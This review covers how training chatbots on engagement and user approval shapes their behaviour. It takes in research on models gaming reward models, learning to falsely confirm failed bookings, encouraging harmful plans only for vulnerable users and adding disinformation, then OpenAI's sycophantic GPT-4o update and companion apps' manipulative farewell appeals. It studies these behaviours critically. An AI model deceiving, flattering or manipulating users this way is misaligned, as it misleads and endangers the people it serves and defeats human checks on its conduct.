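A later Meta project aimed directly at engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators' rankings of how engaging replies were. Predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up helped select training examples. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released to the public beat their predecessors. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users engaged with them.

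Version 12 was the exception. The reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user conversations, an unusually high rate, yet active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Training had raised the model's reward scores without making its replies more appealing to users. In response, the team aimed to keep that preference rate below 65%. Its main checks on replies included length, emoji, sentiment, preachiness and refusals, but none covered whether a character endorsed a user's false belief.

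### Singling out the vulnerable 2%

Testing whether approval training produces deception is harder with real users because it could expose them to harmful advice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to play the users instead. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who rated its replies, and an algorithm made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

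In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. They disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see it for themselves, so the model learned to claim the booking had gone through. In political conversations, it learned to endorse even extreme views. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted encouragement.

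At first, every simulated user in the therapy setting rewarded such encouragement, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore reduced the share to 2% and had everyone else reward sound advice. The model also received a short description of each user, which implied that the vulnerable 2% were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users' harmful plans while advising the others normally. It still did so when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility, as long as other cues separated the two groups.

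Training on users' approval can reward a model for giving harmful encouragement to the few users who like it. As a simplified example, suppose a reply earns one point if the user likes it and nothing otherwise, and that 98% of users like only sound advice while the other 2% like only harmful encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice earns 0.98 points on average, and giving everyone harmful encouragement earns 0.02. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it likes earns 1.00. The gain over giving everyone sound advice is only 0.02, but the reward subtracts nothing for the harm.

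The researchers then tried using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before they could be used as good examples. This helped in some settings, but none of the four filtering methods was best in every setting. Filters catch obvious cases more easily than borderline ones, and in the therapy setting the remaining borderline examples were enough to teach the model clearly harmful behaviour. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned instead to talk people out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

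Adding ordinary safety examples didn't reliably help either, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could give a company false confidence. With only 2% of users vulnerable, the model's scores for sycophancy and toxicity were about the same as before training. Williams and colleagues also found more harmful behaviour after training in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. All of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

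### Winning customers, voters and readers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied competition for an audience. El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, compared two messages at a time and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models on the majority's choices. In a second variant, the models also learned to predict the reasons the simulated people gave.

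The models had instructions to stay truthful, and GPT-4o checked the results against the source material. The table gives the results for the second variant. The gain is how many percentage points above 50% the trained model's win rate was in head-to-head contests with the untrained model.

| Task | Model | Gain | Misrepresentation or disinformation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
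| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False or misleading content increased in five of the six cases. One pitch described a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention the material, and a post about a bombing changed the death toll from "at least 78" to 80. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also rose in both models.

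The size of these effects is easy to exaggerate. El and Zou's abstract reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in the table. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training variants. In the variant with the 6.3-point gain, deception rose 5.7%, from 2.3% to 2.4% of pitches.

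The models did not always win over the audience with falsehoods. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in appeal, and Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate. The results support the claim that training for popularity often increases deception if the reward doesn't penalise it, but they don't show a fixed trade-off between success and honesty.

### What simulated users can and cannot show

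Simulated users let researchers add a known flaw to the feedback and see how training on it changes the model, with more control than a company would have in a test on its customers. Williams and colleagues reduced the share of vulnerable users from 100% to 2%, and the model still identified those users.

The simulation cannot show how many real people would reward harmful advice, or how strongly. The simulated users are also language models, so a trained model may exploit quirks that people don't share. When El and Zou tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, they preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so its appeal carried over to humans. The test doesn't show whether the false claims contributed to that appeal, or whether anyone believed them.

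Not every commercial reward quickly produces deception. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of reinforcement learning towards business outcomes raised the deception rate by only two points, which was not a statistically clear change. Such a short run can't rule out a larger effect from longer training.

### How much of the flattery comes from approval?

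In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested whether models become much more sycophantic at the training stage that uses people's preferences, as they should if approval training were the main source of sycophancy. They studied three open model families whose developers had released copies from each stage of training, and checked whether the models dropped correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions and took users' side in personal dilemmas.

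The models' sycophancy scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model imitates example replies, often raised scores much more. In OLMo 3, it raised social sycophancy (a tendency to protect the user's self-image) from 53% to 84%, and preference training then raised it to 88%.

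This is good evidence that preference training does not cause all flattery. It is weaker evidence about commercial products, because the study covered small open models, not assistants trained on their own users' reactions. Larger, preference-trained models had also written many of the example replies, so some of the flattery could have come from those replies, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

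A small average change can also hide larger changes in both directions. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they had public reward models score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on about 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

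The effect depends largely on who gives the feedback. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found only a weak overall preference for validating replies, often in cases where the user was right. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own prompts, the preferred reply was more validating 28% of the time and less validating 20% of the time. The gap grew from about 9 points to 23 when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries to capture diverse values, annotators chose the less validating reply to such claims slightly more often.

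This contrast fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people reward agreement more when they rate replies to their own prompts, since they may share the mistake in the prompt. The contrast doesn't isolate this effect, because the collections also differ in their questions and instructions. If the conjecture is right, a company that replaces paid annotators with its own users' ratings will get a more flattering model.

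### Why immediate ratings are a poor target

Immediate ratings work well when the user can judge the result at once, for example by running code. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that they work less well for advice about a marriage or a career. The user rates the advice before any later regret sets in, and before any liking for the chatbot fades over the following weeks. The rating also leaves out the effect on the spouse or colleague.

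A thumbs-up also doesn't show why the user liked a reply. Someone who feels betrayed by a friend may value a reply because it is kind or because it agrees that the friend is to blame. If people approve of both, a model trained on their ratings may learn to combine kindness with agreement. In the booking experiment, by contrast, users approved of a false confirmation because they couldn't see that the booking had failed.

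Real users' ratings show a similar problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with "disempowerment potential", roughly a risk that the AI distorts users' beliefs or takes over judgements that should be their own. Conversations where that potential was moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall. A company that trained on these ratings would reward such conversations more often than ordinary ones, although the finding doesn't prove that the risky content earned the approval.

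One alternative is to have evaluators rate advice after they see its likely consequences. *RLHS* (2025) tested this by simulating the consequences of an AI consultant's advice. Models trained on these later ratings served users' interests better than models trained on immediate ones, both in simulations and in experiments with people, and satisfaction stayed high. The method depends on predicting the consequences correctly, which is harder for advice about a divorce than for advice about a purchase.

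Waiting for real consequences avoids that problem but yields little information per reply. A person who sends 20 messages a day for a month receives 600 replies and may then report a single outcome, such as whether they regret a decision. The training process must then identify which of the 600 replies contributed to it. Retention is easier to record but also slow to measure, and Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals can be hard to predict from individual replies. Retention also doesn't show whether the advice was good. Anderson and colleagues would instead measure regret and progress towards the user's own goals, which requires following up with people after the conversation.

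## What happened when ChatGPT was tuned to what users liked?

The best-documented case of a chatbot tuned to users' approval is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI gave its account in a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and in a longer post-mortem published on 2 May. The fullest outside account is a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. The accounts largely agree on the order of events but differ on how clearly staff had warned the company.

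### Usage becomes a measure of success

Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, joined OpenAI in 2022 after working on products at Dropbox and Instacart. He told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues were used to judging a system by how impressive it was, and asked why it mattered whether people used it. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

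According to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished, researchers had already shown users millions of pairs of slightly different replies and used their choices to train updates to GPT-4o, the default model at the time. People involved in the training said staff credited the model with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025.

An early sign of trouble came in March 2025, when OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked staff to look into it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was then checking conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress.

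### The version called HH

For the April update, engineers made many candidate versions of GPT-4o and ran A/B tests on the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the replies of one candidate, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Before the release, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and thought it felt off. It pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

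The post-mortem describes a vaguer warning. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal review. In either case, the company chose good test results over its testers' doubts. It had no pre-release test to measure sycophancy, although flattery was against its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

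OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Users on X and Reddit were soon baiting it into absurd answers. When someone jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believed that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is the shift in weights described in the previous section, but OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Georgetown Law's *Tech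 Brief* reports that Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, also blamed a system message with "unintended behavior effects". The ratings probably contributed a good deal, but it isn't clear how much.

OpenAI said in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In the post-mortem, it also promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.

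### A rollback to another sycophantic version

OpenAI restored a version from late March, which staff called GG, and described it as more balanced. Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors, and that OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains by going back further.

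The rollback removed the most obvious flattery but left a milder form in the default product. The reported reason was the model's coding skill, not engagement. When a company combines coding skill and personality in one model, it can keep a personality it dislikes because it wants the coding skill.

### People in crisis

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. To Vima reports that the Human Line Project, a support group, has compiled 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most involving GPT-4o.

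These counts show that such crises occur, but not how often the chatbot caused them. They include only cases that reached a reporter or a support group, and nobody knows how each person would have fared without ChatGPT. GPT-4o's large share of the 300 cases is also weak evidence that it was unusually dangerous, because it was the default model for most ChatGPT users for much of that period.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, in a given week, about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. The groups overlap, so the figures can't be added.

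Because these signs are so rare, small detection errors matter a great deal. If the software wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 2,000, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. The software will also miss some people in trouble. Even a perfect count would include people who were already ill when they opened the app. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* notes that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year. To find out how often ChatGPT makes matters worse, researchers would have to compare similar people who used different versions of it or didn't use it at all. OpenAI's month-long trial of 981 people with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) came closer to that, but it preceded the April update.

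### GPT-5 and the complaints that it was cold

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional ideas. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reports that in OpenAI's targeted tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% for GPT-4o to under 6% for GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, the share fell by 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers.

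Many users disliked the new model, and some said they felt they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored subscribers' access to GPT-4o. Altman later admitted that the company had botched the launch, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*.

The complaints don't show that people missed being flattered, because GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o as well as less agreeable. Users who called it cold may have missed the friendly manner rather than the agreement. Some subscribers also told OpenAI that they needed more time to move work such as brainstorming for creative projects to the new model.

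### Code Orange and code red

In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

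Palazzolo and Drew report in *OpenAI's GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate* that ChatGPT reached 910 million weekly users, but OpenAI's leaders had wanted a billion by the end of 2025. It is hard to tell how much GPT-5's manner contributed to the shortfall, since Google's Gemini was gaining ground at the same time.

By mid-October, Altman said that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax its restrictions. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and the company planned to allow erotic conversations for adults.

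In early December, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to put side projects aside for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT. In the memo, he asked for "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback, the kind that had contributed to the April failure. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from it. The earlier move towards user feedback had greatly increased daily use, which a person who worked on GPT-4o called "a 'wow' bump".

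Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* that Altman also wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, the public ranking formerly called Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the ranking's voters tended to favour validating replies to invalid moral or interpersonal claims. A company that trains its models to rank highly there has to guard against them picking up the same tendency.

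### The end of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models had the warmth and creative abilities people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The Journal article republished by To Vima reports another reason. People briefed on the decision said that officials had told internal meetings they found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm.

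The 0.1% figure understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could use it. Only customers who paid at least $20 a month had access, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat.

More than 20,000 people signed petitions against GPT-4o's retirement or related decisions. Some users had found the model's emotional closeness a great help. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt and that getting rid of it was "evil". Other users tried to build their own copies through OpenAI's developer interface, where the model was still available (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Shortly before the retirement, a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, attempted suicides, mental breakdowns and, in at least one case, a killing by a ChatGPT user.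 The victims' lawyers argued that OpenAI had put engagement before safety.

### Warmth and sycophancy in the 2026 models

OpenAI now lets users largely decide how warm ChatGPT sounds. In its January announcement, the company describes base styles such as "Friendly" and separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and promises fewer "preachy" replies.

Since October 2025, OpenAI's standard checks before a release have also covered emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide and self-harm. In an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, an updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. Clinicians who reviewed replies on this subject found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies across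 the mental health topics.

In one of OpenAI's sample replies, ChatGPT tells a user who prefers AI to people that they deserve human connection too, then asks what makes talking to ChatGPT feel easier. Platformer objected that the question invites the user to compliment the chatbot and keep talking.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers its autumn 2026 models, includes a mental health benchmark and tests in which simulated users try to provoke bad replies. Good results on these would not rule out everyday sycophancy, because a model can respond well to someone in crisis and still overpraise a business plan. TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'* reports that some users still complained in September 2026 that ChatGPT flattered everyone, but the results of a reporter's five informal attempts to make it do so did not match the complaints.

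OpenAI has also tried to make a persona both more human-like and less deferential. TechRadar's *View your relationship to the user as one of equals* quotes an instruction for the model to "feel no obligation to be subservient". If this works, the chatbot will agree with users less.

### A corrected mistake or a standing pressure?

OpenAI may have measured the wrong thing, noticed within days and fixed it. Or it may have gone back to pleasing users as soon as growth slowed, because it needs them to keep coming back. Which reading is right depends partly on why the A/B testers liked HH when the most vocal users hated it.

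Perhaps the testers would have come to hate the new version too. Compliments that are pleasant in the first chat may become tiresome by the tenth. Someone who tries the model alone also can't tell that it calls everyone a genius, which became obvious once people shared their conversations online. If so, the A/B test failed to measure what users wanted, and a longer one might have caught the problem. The company's interest in keeping its users would then have favoured a less sycophantic model.

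But the people who complained on X and Reddit were a small and unusual part of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. If most of the others liked HH as much as the testers did, the A/B test correctly predicted what would bring people back, and OpenAI withdrew a version that was succeeding by the company's own usage measures. Measuring users' preferences better would not remove that conflict between the usage measures and the decision to withdraw HH. HH was available for only about three days before OpenAI changed its system prompt, which was too short a time to show whether its advantage would last.

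The later events fit the second reading better. Some people stayed attached to GPT-4o until it was retired, so its appeal wasn't just novelty that would have faded during a longer test. When growth slowed, OpenAI set a target for daily use and returned to the kind of feedback that had contributed to the April failure. Staff had also known about the general risk for years. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020, after seeing how dependent some Replika users had become, staff debated whether to let Replika use OpenAI's technology.

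Still, the pressure didn't undo the whole correction. OpenAI retired GPT-4o despite protests from paying customers, and the personality settings it introduced after complaints about GPT-5 restored warmth, which doesn't have to bring sycophancy. OpenAI would face a harder decision if another version raised daily use, as HH did, but did badly on the sycophancy tests that the company has since promised to take into account.

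## How human-like are current products, and do users prefer them that way?

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) scored 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025 on relationship-seeking behaviour. They counted cues such as humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and self-disclosure. The models came from large developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and from smaller ones such as DeepSeek and Cohere.

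### Models became warmer between 2023 and 2025

Each model answered the same 100 prompts once, and GPT-4.1 scored every reply from 1 to 10 against a rubric. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21). On that trend, a typical model from late 2025 scored nearly two points higher than one from late 2023.

To help interpret the scale, Kirk and colleagues compared these models with a version of Llama-3.1-70B whose warmth they could adjust. They found the pattern in its internal activity associated with relationship-seeking replies, called a steering vector, and added or subtracted it while the model wrote. At a strength of +1 the model was warm and sociable, at −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. The median 2025 model scored about the same as the adjusted Llama at a strength of 0.28.

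Kirk and colleagues tested five strengths on users, who found 0.5 the most appealing and 1 too strong. The researchers conclude that current models are close to the strength that affects people most. But current models are at 0.28, barely closer to 0.5 than to 0, so they may still have room to get warmer before users object.

Using GPT-4.1 to judge the 10,000 replies meant people didn't have to read them, but it is also the audit's main weakness. In a calibration study, 297 people rated the adjustable model as more relationship-seeking at higher strengths, which supports the scale for that model. For the other 100 models, the trend depends on GPT-4.1's ratings. If it rates replies with exclamation marks as warmer, for example, a change in punctuation would look like a change in relationship-seeking.

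The prompts also came from a test set that language models wrote to distinguish relationship-seeking replies from relationship-avoiding ones. Ordinary users ask about other things, so the trend is more informative than the level. A single reply to each prompt can't show how a model behaves late in a long conversation, and the audit gives a model with a billion users the same weight as one with a few thousand.

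Kirk and colleagues trained the adjustable model's steering vector on relationship-seeking, not flattery, but the model's sycophancy score still rose from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. Some of this increase may come from the training examples, since replies that show interest in a user often validate them too. Still, a company that makes its model warmer should check whether it has also made it more agreeable.

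Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measured human-like tone without a rubric. Their score uses GPT-2, a small older language model, to compare how probable a text is after "He said" or "She said" with how probable it is after "It said":

human-like tone = log [P(text with "he said" or "she said") / P(text with "it said")]

On a measure of how human-like text sounds, "Hello!" scores positive because people say it and objects don't, while computer code scores negative. Chatbots' replies scored lower than people's answers to the same prompts, but higher than ordinary web text. Because models learn from web text in pre-training, Cheng and colleagues infer that the human-like tone comes from post-training. The inference is plausible but indirect, since much web text isn't conversation.

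### What companion apps reply to "goodbye"

Relationship-seeking behaviour most obviously serves an engagement metric when a user is trying to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp found in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) that many people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app. Farewells appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer companions. They were more common in longer conversations.

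The researchers then sent 200 farewells to each of six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply used an emotional appeal to keep the user from leaving.

| App | Replies with an emotional appeal | Did the app carry ads? |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
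| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The average of 37% in the paper's abstract excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31%. About a third of the appeals suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the character, or offered a reward for staying. In 13% of the appeals, the character held the user back, as in "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave".

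The profit motive could explain the appeals, but the evidence is weak. All five apps that used them sold premium extras, while Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used no appeals and sold no extras. Flourish is only one app, though, and advertising doesn't predict the rates well, since Chai carried ads and had the lowest rate of the five. A possessive reply could also come from how someone wrote the character. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and Character.AI advertises millions of characters created by its users. The audit shows how these apps behaved in 2025, but not whether their makers intended it.

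To test whether the appeals work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a polite farewell or one of five appeals, all of which kept people longer. After the polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. After the most effective appeal, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. De Freitas and colleagues describe the effect in their abstract as "up to 14×", but the added time was less than a minute and a half.

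Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger led some people to answer the other appeals. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. Of 250 people sampled who kept writing after an appeal, three quarters said again that they wanted to leave. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, "one more thing" worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one, so its effect didn't depend on a long-standing bond.

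Some appeals could drive customers away. A further 1,137 people read a farewell from an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, from 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after "I exist solely for you" and 74 after the message in which the app grabs the user's arm. It was 43 after "one more thing", not significantly different from the neutral farewell. A company that ran an A/B test tracking both time spent and cancellations might therefore choose the "one more thing" appeal even if nobody there set out to manipulate anyone.

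Extra messages can lose or make a company money, depending on how the app charges. At the earlier estimate of one cent a message, 3.4 extra messages cost a company with flat subscriptions about three cents. If users buy credits and the company gains four cents a message, they bring in about 13 cents. The experiments don't show whether anyone came back the next day, which matters more to a company that sells subscriptions.

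### Dark patterns and romantic companions

A dark pattern is a deceptive or manipulative design choice, such as making a subscription easy to start and hard to cancel. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), written at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, lists 37 dark patterns that could apply to chatbots, including disguised data collection, simulated vulnerability and pressure to buy.

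The researchers took the patterns from earlier research on websites, games and other technology, then looked for examples in current chatbots. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* describes several. When the researchers asked a Meta AI chatbot to promise not to tell, it replied "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul", although Meta receives the conversation. The companion app Cute AI showed two buttons to people who wanted to leave, "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". ChatGPT's reminder to take a break offered "keep chatting" and "this was helpful", with no option for someone who found it unhelpful.

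Luria told 404 Media that dark patterns are common and shape users' interactions with all the major chatbots. The study doesn't show how common they are, because the team chose examples to illustrate the patterns and didn't count how often they occur. Joshi and colleagues caution that a chatbot may answer differently next time.

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. Several described companions that ended every turn with another question. One participant told his companion, which ran on ChatGPT, that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began to reassure it. In the most serious case, a Character.AI character threatened suicide when the user wanted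 to break up. Another user had based that character on a mentally ill figure in a novel, so the company may not have designed the behaviour.

Chen and Hiniker recruited participants on Reddit, RedNote and Discord and approached people who had posted about their AI relationships, so these accounts can't show how often such behaviour occurs. But it isn't confined to companion apps, since six of the 16 participants had their relationship with a general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek.

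### Which of two replies people choose

Cheng and colleagues analysed more than 400,000 examples of people choosing between two replies, drawn from five collections of human preferences. In all five, the replies people preferred were less human-like on average. Voters in one of the collections, Chatbot Arena, also tended to favour validation, so people can like agreement without liking a human-like tone.

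The differences were small. The largest was about 4%, in PRISM, a collection of ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries that includes many questions about values. People seemed to prefer the more human-like reply only for greetings ("Hi! How can I help you?" over "State your query."), and that difference wasn't statistically significant. Age, gender and race didn't explain people's preferences.

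The general pattern may partly reflect the quality of the models. In one pair of replies, a user asks how old the chatbot is. The rejected reply is "i am 30 years old", while in the preferred one the chatbot explains that it is an AI. The rejected reply sounds more human but is false. If weaker models make more mistakes of this kind, people could prefer less human-like replies simply because they come from better models.

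Comparing versions of the same model avoids this problem. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to sound less human and had annotators compare its replies with the original's on 500 prompts. The annotators preferred the less human-like version on 40% of prompts and the original on 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some found the plainer replies "less wordy", or disliked apologies from a system that cannot feel sorry. Others thought the original was friendlier and more engaging. So a human-like tone gives a company little or no advantage when people compare single answers to ordinary questions. The comparisons used English-language replies from general assistants, and people looking for companionship might choose differently.

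### What people say they want

Most people say they want more human-like AI when researchers ask them directly. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, working at Google, had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes in 2024. Afterwards, 76% said they would prefer an AI that was "more" or "much more" humanlike.

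By "more humanlike", many people may have meant a chatbot that follows the conversation better, rather than one that claims feelings or tries to be their friend. When asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether it understood their perspective and 23% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth, consciousness or a soul. A company could make a chatbot better at following conversations without any relationship-seeking behaviour. If this is what people meant, it would also explain how they can ask for human-like AI and still not prefer replies with a human-like tone.

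People also complain about flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments made on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT between July and December 2025. Many users found routine praise irritating, and one wanted ChatGPT to "just answer the damn question directly". But some people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation sought out affirming replies for emotional support. The researchers searched for words related to sycophancy, so their sample overrepresents people who had noticed it and cared enough to write about it. The study is therefore better evidence that users react differently to flattery than of how common each reaction is.

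### Human-like design in six countries

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues then tested the effects of human-like design on 400 people each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. They independently varied the chatbot's presentation and how sociable it was, which gave four versions. Half the participants saw a human emoji and a name such as Alex, and the chatbot used informal language and varied its reply times as a person would. The other half saw a robot emoji and got uniform, neutral replies. The chatbot was also either warm, empathetic and inclined to ask social questions, or factual and focused on the task. Each participant talked to one version about everyday subjects such as food.

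People rated the version that was human-like in both respects about 0.4 points more human than the plainest one on a five-point scale. It also increased engagement by a quarter of a standard deviation. The paper describes this measure in one place as the number of messages and in others as their average length. The more human-like chatbot also wrote longer replies, and people may simply have matched their length.

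Human-like design didn't change how much participants trusted the chatbot. In a game with real rewards, they chose how many points, from 0 to 100, to entrust to it, and the average was almost the same for the most and least human-like versions. The experiment was large enough to rule out all but a small difference. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and intelligence didn't change either, which may be why people didn't trust it more. The conversations were everyday talk about food, so the result may not hold for medical or financial advice.

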